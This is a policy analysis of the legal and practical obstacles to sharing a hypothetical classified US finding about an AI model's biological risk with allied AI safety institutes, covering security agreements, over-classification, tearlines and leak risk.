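Information removed from the Restricted Data category may still be hard to share. Officials can move data about the military use of nuclear weapons into the ordinary classification system, but the U.S. Code still requires an agreement for cooperation before the data goes abroad. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) also requires the Energy Department to check its national security documents for Restricted Data before releasing or declassifying them. An Energy Department report on tests of one AI model with both nuclear and biological questions would need this check, even if the ally wanted only the biological findings.

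Congress could pass a similar law for biology. If the law made all data on the design, manufacture or use of biological weapons secret from creation but provided no route for sharing it abroad, officials could no longer release the hypothetical test questions to the UK. The law might also cover a breakdown of the uplift results if it revealed which steps the model had made easier. Even if CAISI, the State Department and British officials all supported the release, they would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

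The law could also close the indirect route through the developer. If it covered private work, as the nuclear law does in the government's interpretation, a developer could no longer brief UK AISI on the restricted details of its own experiment. An American scientist at the company might break the law by sending the results to a colleague in its London office.

Deciding what the law covered would also be hard. Few people outside weapons and reactor programmes need nuclear weapons data, but vaccine researchers and public health laboratories study many of the properties that could make a pathogen useful as a weapon. A broad definition could therefore delay warnings about natural outbreaks as well as about AI models. A narrow one would do less harm, but developers and scientists would still need a quick way to check whether a result was secret. CAISI could probably still give allies an overall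 risk level, since that would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

Congress could avoid the worst of these problems by including a way to share findings with foreign governments in the law from the start. The civil nuclear provision for sharing health and safety information would be a better model than the one for weapons information. A similar provision for biology could allow exchanges for outbreak preparation and for testing AI models, with governments that had agreed to protect the information. Congress should not copy the nuclear rule that a partner must already have made substantial progress on weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its members from developing biological weapons.

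### Over-marking and the Iraq dispute

Even when no statute bans release, officials may mark information NOFORN that allies could safely have. Byman (2025) argues that complicated procedures for releasing US intelligence often lead officials to default to NOFORN even when the information does not involve highly sensitive sources or methods. An official who overuses the marking can avoid blame for a leak, and the ally who goes without the information may never know it existed.

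During the Iraq war, British and Australian officers worked beside Americans in the allied air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, but The Telegraph reported that they had to leave the room during some briefings. They could not use the American computers and had to ask an American to run searches for them. Some of the information they could not see had come from their own countries' intelligence services. A US Air Force colonel told a conference that the allies were not allowed to see it once the Americans had labelled it secret.

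Bob Woodward's *State of Denial* gives similar examples, which the Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007) reproduces. British pilots flying American warplanes could not read parts of the manuals. British operatives in Iraq gave raw intelligence to an American centre. The centre used it in a report marked NOFORN, which the British could not see.

Tony Blair and John Howard, the British and Australian prime ministers, complained directly to President George W. Bush several times. In July 2004, Bush signed a directive lifting NOFORN for the two countries when they were planning combat operations, training with Americans or working on counterterrorism. According to Woodward, the Pentagon responded by starting to build a separate network for the allies, because it did not want to give them the years of material stored on the main one. Officials were still arguing about what "access" meant in January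 2005. In October 2006, Howard said he had been told the information was now flowing, but that it had taken "a lot of pushing".

The dispute was about more than the secrecy of sources. The Telegraph noted that the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had freely shared information from top-secret sources inside the Iraqi military. Much of the withheld material was aerial imagery, some of it from drones that were already well known. The Nautilus Institute's *Australian-US intelligence relations* reports that John Negroponte, the US intelligence chief, admitted in 2005 that the United States had sometimes been "a bit too categorical" in withholding information from allies.

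One AI report would be easier to release than a military network full of old documents. But staff could make the same mistake by marking the whole addendum NOFORN, including the test questions, because one paragraph of intelligence carries that marking. Allies were still dealing with the problem long after Iraq. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) proposed removing the restriction entirely for Five Eyes representatives who work in US intelligence agencies.

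Over-marking is easiest to spot when a partner cannot read a report based on information it supplied, or when every page is marked NOFORN although only one paragraph came from a sensitive source. A US agency that wants to share an intelligence report can challenge the restriction. The originator must explain a denial in writing and consider alternative wording. The Director of National Intelligence can settle disputes the agencies cannot resolve.

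### No cleared recipient

A release that follows every rule can still fail to reach the people who could use it if nobody at the foreign AI institute is cleared to read it. Institutes outside government face a further complication under Directive 403, because foreign nationals with no affiliation to a state are not eligible recipients unless the Director of National Intelligence designates them. Singapore's institute was in a university centre in 2024, so American officials might have to send the intelligence to a ministry instead.

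The failure may first show up in the institute's own work. If Japan's institute tested the model with simple prompts and reported that it seemed safe, Japanese officials who knew about the US finding might be unable to tell the testers why the results differed. American officials can reduce this risk if, before sending anything, they ask for the names of the cleared people who will use the finding.

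At meetings with several countries, the Defense Department lets its officials disclose information only up to the classification level that every government present may receive. If one of ten governments could not receive classified information, the department's experts could discuss only unclassified material with the whole group. They could tell some members more in separate briefings, but those members could not repeat it to the others.

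### Delay beyond the release date

Time is especially short for an AI finding because the developer may already have chosen a release date for the model. Intelligence agencies should generally answer routine requests for foreign release within seven working days. If they cannot, they must give the reason and the date they expect to decide.

In the hypothetical case, even these targets leave little time. Suppose another agency takes the full 30 days it has to decide whether to classify the finding, and an intelligence agency then takes seven working days to approve its release. Together these would take at least 39 of the 42 days before the model comes out. British testers would have at most three days to receive the addendum, repeat the test and advise ministers. A request to release the uplift results to a second country, or a dispute about one paragraph, could use up that time.

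The seven-day target may not apply, since a finding about AI and biology may not be routine. The Director of National Intelligence has to authorise releases on subjects that existing guidance does not cover. Officials would also need to coordinate with other departments before giving a foreign minister a briefing that could look like a statement of US policy. Commerce has published no deadline for its foreign release decisions.

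Officials can tell whether a decision on sharing a finding will come too late by comparing its expected date with the model's release date. If it will, they can ask for an expedited answer or send a less sensitive version first. Before testing begins, CAISI could also agree which agencies must approve sharing and who in London is cleared to receive the finding, much as the Defense Department plans for foreign involvement at the start of its weapons programmes.

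The intelligence agencies have separate criteria for emergencies, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*. The Energy Department can also disclose classified information in an emergency to people who are not normally eligible to receive it, though its order does not specify whether they can be foreign officials. Staff must disclose only the minimum necessary, explain how to protect the information and have each recipient sign a nondisclosure agreement. A developer's plan to release a model might not count as an emergency by itself. The case would be stronger if there were intelligence that a group was preparing to use the model as soon as it became available.

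## Which allies and network members can receive classified findings

Once US officials approve a release, the receiving government must have promised to protect the material, and the person who reads it must have a clearance and a need to know. The UK could probably receive the Secret addendum to the hypothetical report before the model comes out, but Kenya probably could not. Several other Network members have agreements with the US that protect military secrets but may not cover results from a civilian testing centre.

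The wording of these agreements matters because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. A general security agreement can cover all classified information that two governments exchange. A narrower version, the general security of military information agreement (GSOMIA), covers defence secrets. Both permit sharing but do not require it.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the public record leaves the point open.

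| Recipient | Security agreement with the US | Does it cover civil agencies? | Cleared staff and secure systems at the AI institute | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General security agreement, 1961 | Unconfirmed | Some posts need clearance; systems unconfirmed | How many biologists at the institute hold a clearance |
| Australia | General agreement, 2002 | Yes, all departments and agencies | Unconfirmed; the institute is new | Whether the institute can store classified material |
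| Canada | In place; date unconfirmed | Classified contracts; test results unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Which agreement would apply to a CAISI result |
| EU | General agreement, 2007 | Yes, the Commission and the Council | Unconfirmed | How many AI Office staff hold a national clearance |
| France | NATO agreement, 1997; bilateral terms unconfirmed | Under the NATO agreement, only for NATO work | Likely in some partner agencies, otherwise unconfirmed | The scope of any bilateral agreement |
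| Japan | Military information agreement, 2007 | Yes, if the information is defence-related | Unconfirmed | Whether the institute's staff count as government officials |
| South Korea | Military information agreement, generally dated to 1987 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Whether the defence ministry could pass a finding to the institute |
| Singapore | Military information agreement, 1983 | Partly, through a 2007 science agreement | Unconfirmed | Whether a civil biological result counts as military information |
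| Kenya | None in the US treaty list of 2007 | No known agreement | Unconfirmed | Whether the two governments have signed one since |

### The Five Eyes members

Five Eyes began as a signals intelligence arrangement in March 1946, when British and American authorities signed the UKUSA Agreement and promised to exchange what they learned from foreign communications, including intercepted messages, broken codes and translations. Sharing was the default, and either party needed the other's agreement to exclude a subject. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years.

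This agreement does not cover CAISI's test results, because the testers watched volunteers work with a chatbot and did not intercept messages. It would cover an intercepted conversation in which a group discussed using the model. The US National Security Agency could send that conversation to its British counterpart, GCHQ, through a channel the two have used for decades. British intelligence officers might therefore learn that a group wants to use the model before British testers learn that the model would help it.

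Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, the four countries in both Five Eyes and the Network, also have two arrangements for biological defence. Their defence departments work together on research and on equipment such as detectors and protective clothing under a memorandum of understanding on chemical, biological and radiological defence. The Medical Countermeasures Consortium, which includes their health departments as well, works on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests.

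Both groups could use parts of the hypothetical finding. If the detailed uplift results showed that the model made one type of attack easier, the consortium could prioritise a drug or vaccine against it, and defence scientists could check whether existing detectors would pick it up. The elicitation method and the safeguard bypass are a poor match for both groups, since testing software is outside their usual work.

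Neither group includes the AI institutes, but both can draw on biologists with security clearances. If the US government agreed, a British defence scientist who received the uplift results could explain them to UK AISI. The four governments could make this easier by starting a joint project on AI testing under the memorandum before any model produces an alarming result.

The UK's general security agreement with the United States dates from 14 April 1961. American officials confirmed, in a note on arms exports published by the UK government, that the agreement lets employees with British clearances see classified US defence articles. UK AISI's testers would therefore probably not need a separate American clearance. However, the note deals with defence articles, so it is unclear whether the agreement also covers test results from the Commerce Department. UK AISI tells applicants that some posts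 need a higher clearance than its standard one, so it is further along than an institute that has not begun to clear its staff.

Even the British and Americans have kept the right to withhold some classified information from each other. In a 1950 policy statement in the US State Department's historical records, they favoured a "full and frank interchange" of classified military information and intelligence, except in certain declared fields. Either government could add "newly-developed fields" to the exceptions by notifying the other. The statement is old, but the US could make a similar exception for AI testing if it thought its methods gave it an advantage.

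Australia has the clearest agreement for this purpose. It signed a treaty with the United States in June 2002, which took effect that November. According to the Parliament of Australia, the treaty sets uniform standards for exchanging classified information between all departments and agencies of the two governments. Commerce could therefore send the addendum to Australia's industry department without showing that the information was military. The treaty is legally binding, unlike the three arrangements from 1950 and 1962 that it replaced.

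The Australian AI Safety Institute would still have to meet the treaty's conditions. Each site that handles classified material must keep a register of the people cleared to see it. The treaty also allows supplementary arrangements for particular agencies. CAISI and the Australian institute could use one to agree in advance on how to handle test questions.

Canada's position is harder to establish. *Greater opportunities for Canadian companies doing business with the Ministry of Defence*, from Canada's procurement department (PSPC), lists the United States among the countries with which Canada has an arrangement to protect classified information in contracts. An American agency could use such an arrangement to hire a Canadian company for classified work, but a warning from CAISI to Canada's institute would not be part of a contract. Canadian intelligence agencies could receive the threat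 assessment through Five Eyes. The institute funds academics outside government to do much of its research, and they would need clearances before working on the addendum.

### The European Union and France

The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) applies to any classified information, military or not, that the two sides exchange and whose disclosure could harm their interests. It defines the EU as the Council, the Council's secretariat and the European Commission, so it covers the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The two sides signed the agreement on 30 April 2007, and the Council still relied on it in 2024 for cooperation on satellite launches.

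American officials must normally send written material to the Council's chief registry officer, who forwards it to the Commission and the member states. If the hypothetical finding were sent this way in a Secret addendum, it could reach 27 governments before a biologist at the AI Office read it. CAISI could avoid this by using an exception for information that only specific American officials may see, which would let it address the addendum to named officials or a particular office through the Commission's own security registry.

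Before any exchange, the responsible authorities must agree that the recipient can protect the information. On the American side, these are the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce is not among them, so CAISI would need help from other departments even if Commerce had classified the finding.

The EU relies on each staff member's home country to investigate them for a clearance, so a German and a Spanish biologist on the same AI Office team could wait different lengths of time for permission to read the same page. Under the Commission's security rules, a cleared official also needs the Commission's authorisation to see EU information at the equivalent of Confidential or above. If the AI Office wanted an outside company to run the questions, it would need written American consent and would have to check the company's staff and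 premises.

The AI Office is also a regulator, and it would need American approval before using the test questions in a case against the developer.

Differences in classification markings could also slow sharing with the United States. The agreement gives no US equivalent for the EU's lowest level, RESTREINT UE. Australian officials told their parliament that the United States treats Australia's Restricted material as Confidential. If the AI Office marked its own test results RESTREINT UE, the two sides would have to agree on how CAISI should handle them.

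France can receive EU material as a member state, and the EU agreement does not change member states' own agreements with the United States. France and the United States are also parties to a 1997 agreement among NATO allies on classified information. It covers information that allies submit to NATO or give one another for a NATO programme, project or contract. It would cover a CAISI finding if NATO were running a project on AI and biological threats. The scope of any bilateral agreement covering a direct release is unconfirmed.

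UK AISI names the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) as the French member of the network. INESIA has an advantage in receiving classified findings because the French government gave a leading role in it to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, which also oversees the protection of state secrets. However, INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies, and they differ in their experience with classified work. Staff at the national cybersecurity agency are used to it, while many researchers at Inria, a public research institute for computer science, may not hold clearances. A US official would therefore need to ask which part of INESIA would run the test.

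### Japan and South Korea

Japan has a binding agreement with the United States, but it would cover the hypothetical finding only if the finding were "defense-related". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement Between The Government Of Japan And The Government Of The United States* (2007) covers such information when the defence departments produce or hold it. It also covers such information from "other relevant authorities", so a civil agency can take part.

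The weapons-related test questions would probably qualify. The uplift study is less certain, because its volunteers were civilians and it tested a commercial model. American officials could argue that any result about biological weapons concerns defence, but Japanese officials would have to agree before both sides could be confident that the agreement protected the study.

The agreement allows government officials to read the material if they have a clearance and need it for their duties. Japan's AI institute is part of an agency that promotes information technology and is outside the ministries, so its testers may not count as government officials. If they do not, Japan might have to treat the institute as a contractor, and the agreement would then require security inspections, a register of cleared staff and proof that the site can protect the material. Only people with clearances may translate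 the material, which could delay a test whose questions arrive in English.

Japan has passed two laws that allow more people to hold security clearances. The first, in force since December 2014, protects designated secrets about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. It could cover a warning that a terrorist group wanted to use the AI model. The second, in force since May 2025, created clearances for sensitive economic information and opened them to company employees as well as officials. It deals mainly with vital infrastructure and the supply of critical goods, so a finding that an AI system could help someone attack a water company would fit it more easily than a finding that the system could help a novice in a laboratory.

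Neither law changes the scope of the 2007 agreement. An engineer at the Japanese institute might hold one of the new clearances and still be unable to receive the addendum, because the clearance covers economic information, while the agreement covers defence information. A defence official in Tokyo could lawfully receive the weapons-related questions but might lack the technical knowledge to run them.

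South Korea's agreement with the United States, generally dated to 1987, also covers military information, so the defence ministry is the most likely recipient of classified findings. The Korean AI institute is outside the ministry, in a public research institute. The ministry could tell the institute's testers that the model should be re-examined, but only if Washington agreed to that disclosure.

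An information-sharing agreement can become a bargaining chip, as South Korea's agreement with Japan did. The two countries signed a military information agreement in November 2016. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime history, Seoul announced that it would end the agreement. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to expire. A dispute that had nothing to do with AI could therefore have affected an AI warning that depended on the agreement.

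### Singapore and Kenya

A military information agreement between Singapore and the United States took effect on 9 March 1983. A later computer security agreement between the US Department of Defense and Singapore's defence ministry is subject to it. Neither mentions AI institutes, though a third agreement comes closer to doing so.

The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America and the Government of Singapore on Cooperation in Science and Technology for Homeland/Domestic Security Matters* (2007) connects two civil bodies, the US Department of Homeland Security and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Its subjects include threat assessments, the testing of security technology and the detection of infectious diseases. The agreement would arguably cover a joint project to test whether AI models could help someone cause an outbreak.

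The agreement also lets universities take part, which would help because Singapore's AI institute was in a university centre in 2024. The ministry would need a formal arrangement with the university and written American approval. The two governments must also identify any need for classified information before they settle a project's terms. That procedure would suit a long testing programme better than a warning that has to arrive within six weeks.

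The definition of classified information is the main obstacle. Although civil ministries run the science agreement, it gives the term the same meaning as "classified military information" in the 1983 agreement, so a CAISI scientist could not safely assume that a biological result from Commerce qualified. The science agreement has a separate category for controlled unclassified information. US officials could use that category for test questions that were sensitive but contained no weapons secrets, provided the two governments had set up a suitable project.

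There is no sign that Kenya has a security agreement with the United States. The US government's *Bilateral Treaties in Force as of November 1, 2007* (2007) lists three defence agreements with Kenya, on military aid, training and peacekeeping, but none on protecting classified information. The two governments may have signed one since. However, the White House's *Kenya State Visit to the United States* (2024) announced none among its security plans, even though President Biden was about to make Kenya a Major Non-NATO Ally, a status for close military partners.

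During the same visit, the two governments also promised to share more information on counterterrorism, and Kenya was joining Operation Gallant Phoenix, in which countries exchange information about terrorists. A warning about a particular group could be shared through these channels if US intelligence officials approved it. The governments also set up a dialogue on AI that could cover national security, and the US AI Safety Institute planned to work with Kenya's equivalent, the Imagine Tech and Action Lab, on guidance for safety tests.

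Kenya also lacks a security agreement with the United States, but the two countries cooperate on biological threats. The US State Department's *Agreement between the United States of America and Kenya* on reducing biological threats took effect in April 2017, and the two countries extended it in April 2022. Their health agencies have worked together for decades. If these links are still active, US officials could use them to warn Kenyan public health staff that a new model raised the risk of an attack, without sharing classified details. Kenya could then prepare its laboratories, though its AI institute could not repeat the test behind the warning.

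### Counting the pairs

Four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes. Of the 45 possible pairs of Network members, 39 (87%) include at least one member outside that partnership. New Zealand can receive Five Eyes intelligence about people who might misuse a model, but it can't compare test results through the Network because it isn't a member.

At least ten of the 39 pairs that include a member outside Five Eyes have their own agreements, so the gap is smaller than the count suggests. The United States has agreements with the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Canada has arrangements for classified contracts with France, the EU institutions and Singapore. The UK government's *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* with Japan protects the classified material that the two countries exchange. The Parliament of Australia holds the text of an agreement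 between Australia and the EU, and Japan and South Korea also have an agreement. Including the six Five Eyes pairs, the total is at least 16 of the 45 pairs.

These agreements vary too much to count as 16 working channels for AI findings. The United States has some form of security agreement with at least seven of the other nine members, but only the texts with Australia and the EU clearly cover civil bodies handling non-military information. Even under those two, the AI institute needs cleared staff and secure premises. If an agreement lets only a defence ministry receive the addendum, the institute's testers still cannot read it, so the count understates the gap for these pairs.

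Bilateral agreements also do not automatically allow sharing within a group. Britain and Japan have their own agreement, but under originator control they could not discuss the American test questions with each other without US permission.

Before the Network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested sharing methods for evaluating national security risks only within a smaller group, possibly the institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships and suitable security infrastructure. Security infrastructure is the more useful condition for choosing recipients, because a government trusted with secrets through Five Eyes, such as Canada's, may still have an AI institute without a secure room. Japan and France might also meet both conditions if their institutes obtained security clearances for a few specialists.

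Members left out of a small group would be slower to learn that their own tests were too weak, and some might decide to rely on the developer's account of its model. The case for a small group is therefore much stronger for weapons-related questions than for general advice on elicitation.

### Agreements between institutes

AI institutes have also signed agreements with one another. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to plan a joint test and explore staff exchanges. In 2026 UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the new Australian institute. According to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, the two plan to share insights into what AI systems can do, carry out joint research, exchange staff and develop best practice for testing. UK AISI has similar agreements with research bodies in other major economies.

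ITPro reported no provision for classified exchange in the UK-Australia memorandum. The two governments have other agreements for that, including the UK-Australia *Agreement on Defence and Security Cooperation* (2025). That agreement defines classified information as material in any form that needs protection and carries a marking under the originating country's rules. The institutes can use the memorandum to help decide what they want to share, but they may share it only if the two governments' security rules allow it.

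The memorandum is still useful for sharing the unclassified parts of a finding. If UK AISI found that simple prompts made the hypothetical model look safer than it was, the institute could show Australian testers a better general testing method. The Australians might then discover the danger using their own questions.

Adan and colleagues proposed that the Network set up its own formal channels, with secure procedures for exchanging technical details. They compared this to how the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, helps financial intelligence units exchange information securely. Such channels could protect a developer's secrets and unclassified test questions, but they could carry classified findings only if the participating governments also approved the system, the recipients and each release.

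Staff exchanges do not remove the need for that approval. Suppose a British biologist reads the American addendum in London and then moves to the Australian institute for six months. She could teach her new colleagues how to design an uplift study, but she would need American consent to tell them which questions the model had answered.

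## Preparing a version that more countries can see

US officials can reach more countries by writing shorter versions of the hypothetical finding that leave out the test questions, detailed uplift results and intelligence that make it hard to share. They could produce four documents: the full report for one or two close allies, a tearline for other partners with cleared staff, an unclassified warning for the whole Network and a statement for the public.

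### How tearlines work

US intelligence agencies have followed a common policy on tearlines, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, since September 2012. A tearline gives the substance of a more sensitive report without revealing its sources, methods or operational details. Its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original, so an agency should not tell the UK that a group is probably seeking an AI model's help and then tell Japan that this is only a remote possibility.

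A tearline may still be classified. The policy calls for fewer restrictions on who can see it and for a lower classification "when possible", so the tearline of a Top Secret report might be Secret. Agencies must follow the usual foreign disclosure rules before sending a tearline abroad.

Agencies must normally attach a tearline to any report that contains threat information and carries an originator control marking. Finished assessments that combine several kinds of sources are exempt, which probably includes the CIA's assessment of who might misuse the hypothetical model. CAISI would then have to ask the CIA for a tearline. It could propose a sentence that Japanese testers would find useful, but the CIA would have to approve the wording. If the CIA refused, it would have to give a reason.

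Agencies should generally answer a routine request within seven calendar days. They have 24 hours to answer an urgent one. The policy defines urgency as an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or the United States, so a threat to Kenyans alone would not qualify.

These deadlines apply to intelligence agencies, not to CAISI's own test results, though CAISI could adopt similar ones. Speed would matter because, as Byman (2025) points out in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, tearlines often take a long time to produce and give an ally only part of the information.

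### Four versions of the hypothetical finding

The table shows what each version could include. The countries are examples, and each would still have to meet the conditions for receiving classified material.

| Version | Readers | What it would say | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Cleared testers in the UK and possibly Australia | The model made novices far more likely to complete a dangerous biological task. The report breaks down the result, includes the test questions and elicitation method, and assesses who might misuse the model. | Anything that would identify an intelligence source |
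| Tearline | Cleared officials in Japan, France and the EU | The named model gave novices a large advantage over the internet, and testers are confident in the result. At least one group has looked for this kind of help. | The questions, the breakdown and the group's identity |
| Unclassified warning | All nine other Network members | The named model, due out on a given date, carries a higher biological risk than earlier models. Simple tests may miss the danger, so members should use stronger elicitation and contact CAISI before relying on a reassuring result. | The intelligence and all dangerous technical detail |
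| Public statement | Anyone | Government testing found a raised biological risk, and the developer is strengthening its safeguards. | Nearly all the evidence |

The full report would let UK AISI repeat the test and look for mistakes. Japanese officials who received only the tearline version could not do that, but they could advise ministers and ask the police to watch for attempts to misuse the model.

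This approach works only if the unclassified warning is useful on its own, because some Network members would receive nothing else. Kenyan officials who read it could ask the developer to delay the release in Kenya or to restrict biology questions there, and they could ask public health laboratories to prepare. They would not be able to check the American result, so the warning should state how confident the testers are and that the evidence comes from a study with volunteers. Without those details, a minister would have little evidence to weigh against the developer's assurance that the model is safe.

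The warning would be almost useless without the model's name and release date. "A forthcoming AI model may increase biological risk" could describe many products, so Kenyan officials would not know which company to call. CAISI might need the developer's permission to include the name and date, and could ask for it before testing starts.

A public statement helps other governments less and is harder to time. If CAISI announced a weakness in the model's safeguards before the developer fixed it, the announcement would encourage people to exploit it. CAISI could wait for the fix or, if there was none by release day, publish only the risk level. The intelligence agencies' policy offers little guidance on this because, as FAS's *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* notes, it does not explicitly extend to sharing information with the public.

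The developer needs its own document, with the details of the bypass and perhaps some idea of who might use it. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) warns that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI. She expects that information about how hostile groups or states try to use these models will stay highly classified. Without some of that information, the developer's engineers might spend the six weeks repairing the wrong weakness.

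CAISI would do best to write the unclassified warning first. It could send that version in the first week and add the tearline once the other agencies had approved it. If officials began with the full report and cut it down, a dispute over a paragraph not meant for Kenya might delay Kenya's warning.

Someone should also read all four versions side by side before any of them goes out, because a reader who has two versions may be able to guess what is missing. Later changes have to reach every recipient too. Otherwise, a government that hasn't heard that the developer repaired the bypass could keep restricting the model for months.

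### Thurnherr's three categories

Officials also need a way to decide which facts belong in the Network's version. Thurnherr proposed one for the UK and US institutes. She assumes that a piece of information would be useful to share and then asks two questions about it:

- Does it include potentially sensitive proprietary information?
- Could it advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks if it leaked?

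The answers (yes, no or unclear) put the information in one of three categories.

| Category | Answers | What to do | Her examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Share with the Network by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | At least one unclear, neither yes | Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, pre-deployment results shared after release |
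| "High Trust" | Yes to at least one | Do not share with the Network for now, but consider telling a trusted ally | Pre-deployment results shared before release, early access to a model, model weights |

Thurnherr was writing about information sharing by the two institutes in general, and some of her examples would belong in a different category if the subject were classified biology. She puts detailed evaluation methods, including test tasks and ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities, in the "Gray Area". But prompts that draw out dangerous biological answers from the hypothetical model would clearly increase security risks if they leaked, so by her own second question they belong under "High Trust". She accepts that her categories are broad and that results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another.

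Her treatment of test results is a bigger problem for a warning. The uplift result would be classed as "High Trust" the day before the model's release and "Gray Area" the day after. This makes sense if the main danger is a leak to competitors, because release makes many of the developer's secrets less valuable. But a warning is most useful before release, when governments can still ask for a delay or a fix.

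Officials could reduce this conflict by sharing the warning without the detailed results. Thurnherr suggests that less detailed versions of some sensitive reports could go to the whole Network. A risk level with a recommended action would reveal much less than a set of scores. In addition to her two questions, officials could ask what the recipient could do with the information before release that it could not do afterwards.

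Thurnherr also warns against a research "monoculture". If all ten institutes adopted the American elicitation method, they could all miss the same danger. CAISI could tell other members that simple tests are inadequate without asking them to give up their own methods.

### A network with tiers

Thurnherr sorts information, while Adan and colleagues propose sorting the members. In their 2024 commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they suggested three levels of membership:

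- Core members would have established AI institutes, full voting rights and access to everything the Network shares. They would also need strong cybersecurity.
- Associate members would have newer AI safety programmes. They could join working groups and use some shared material, but could not vote.
- Observers could include other governments, companies, universities and international organisations. They would contribute to particular projects.

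The proposal would work best for sensitive but unclassified material. Core members could receive a detailed warning describing the elicitation method, while associate members would receive a basic one. The Network would need to agree on a minimum security standard, and each institute would know what it had to do to become a core member.

The tiers would work less well for classified material because they depend mainly on how developed an institute is. Singapore's institute might qualify as a core member through its technical work but still have no legal way to receive a Secret document from CAISI. A core member with "full access" could also resent learning that other core members had seen a longer version. Adan and colleagues recognise that formal tiers could disappoint some participants. They suggest that associate or observer status could be a way to include Chinese organisations. Including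 them would make a separate channel for sensitive material even more important.

A simpler first step would be to agree on how to send an emergency message. The Future Society's *Safer together*, written before the Network's first meeting, suggested protocols for emergency communication, data sharing and joint evaluations as part of a rapid response to AI incidents. A list of people CAISI could call at any hour would help with the hypothetical finding even if members never agreed on tiers.

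### How much sharing adds to the risk of a leak

Sending a document to more governments raises the chance that one of them will leak it. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients would leak it within a year would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 8% for four recipients and 18% for ten.

The 2% figure is invented for illustration, but the calculation shows that time matters as much as numbers. The next table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer periods.

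| How long the information stays sensitive | Four recipients | Ten recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| One year | 8% | 18% |
| Ten years | 55% | 87% |

A bypass that the developer will fix in six weeks is better suited to wider sharing than the weapons-related questions, which could stay dangerous for years. Even four recipients are a lot for information that must stay secret for a decade.

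Leaks are unlikely to be independent. If ten institutes store the document on one shared system, a single break-in could expose every copy. In the extreme case, where either all ten leak or none do, the yearly risk stays at 2% and the formula greatly overstates it. But a shared system holding ten governments' secrets is a more attractive target, so each recipient's risk might rise above 2%.

Recipients also differ in how well they protect information. If nine of them each have a 1% yearly chance of leaking and the tenth has a 10% chance, the total risk is again about 18%, but it falls below 9% if officials leave out the tenth. The choice of recipients can matter more than their number, and intelligence services seem to act accordingly. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims's view that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of what the others share.

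The sum leaves out the risk that the hypothetical report could leak from Washington even if no ally ever saw it. The United States has exposed its allies' secrets several times. Byman's examples include Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, which allegedly included material from Five Eyes partners, and leaks of British intelligence to the American media in 2017. In almost all of his cases, the damage to cooperation was short-lived.

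Officials have to weigh the risk of a leak against the harm that could come from not warning. Sharing with ten recipients instead of four raises the yearly risk of a leak by about 10 percentage points. If a leak would do as much harm as a successful warning would prevent, telling the other six is worthwhile only if the warning has more than about a 10% chance of succeeding. For information that stays sensitive for six weeks, the threshold is about 1.4%. It is lower still for the unclassified warning, because a leak of that document would reveal very little.

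The harm from withholding a warning from an ally is easy to underestimate because nobody can be sure what the ally would have done with it. A leak is easier to see, since it has a date and often a known culprit. Withholding, like over-marking, is also safer for the official. Byman argues that US agencies punish improper sharing and seldom reward sharing done well.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, the US government tried and failed to find a workable way to share unclassified but dangerous research with only some foreign scientists.

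The research was about H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread among people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers and recommended publishing them without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

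In December 2011 the US government asked the two journals to leave out those details. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, called the request unprecedented. At the same time, officials began working on a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate public health need. They had good reason to include foreign scientists, since the virus was endemic in other parts of the world.

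On 30 December, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research could undermine a new international framework for pandemic flu preparedness. Its statement appears in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). In February, the WHO brought experts together to clarify the facts and discuss who should have access to the findings. The two scientists presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers.

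The plan for restricted access had meanwhile run into legal trouble, partly because of export-control laws. In GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), board member Michael Imperiale said officials had ruled out a system that would give the papers to some people and not others, which seemed to leave only publishing in full or not at all. The Dutch government also used its own export-control laws to stop Fouchier, who worked in Rotterdam, from sending his revised paper to the American journal *Science* without its permission, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

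The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its position. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

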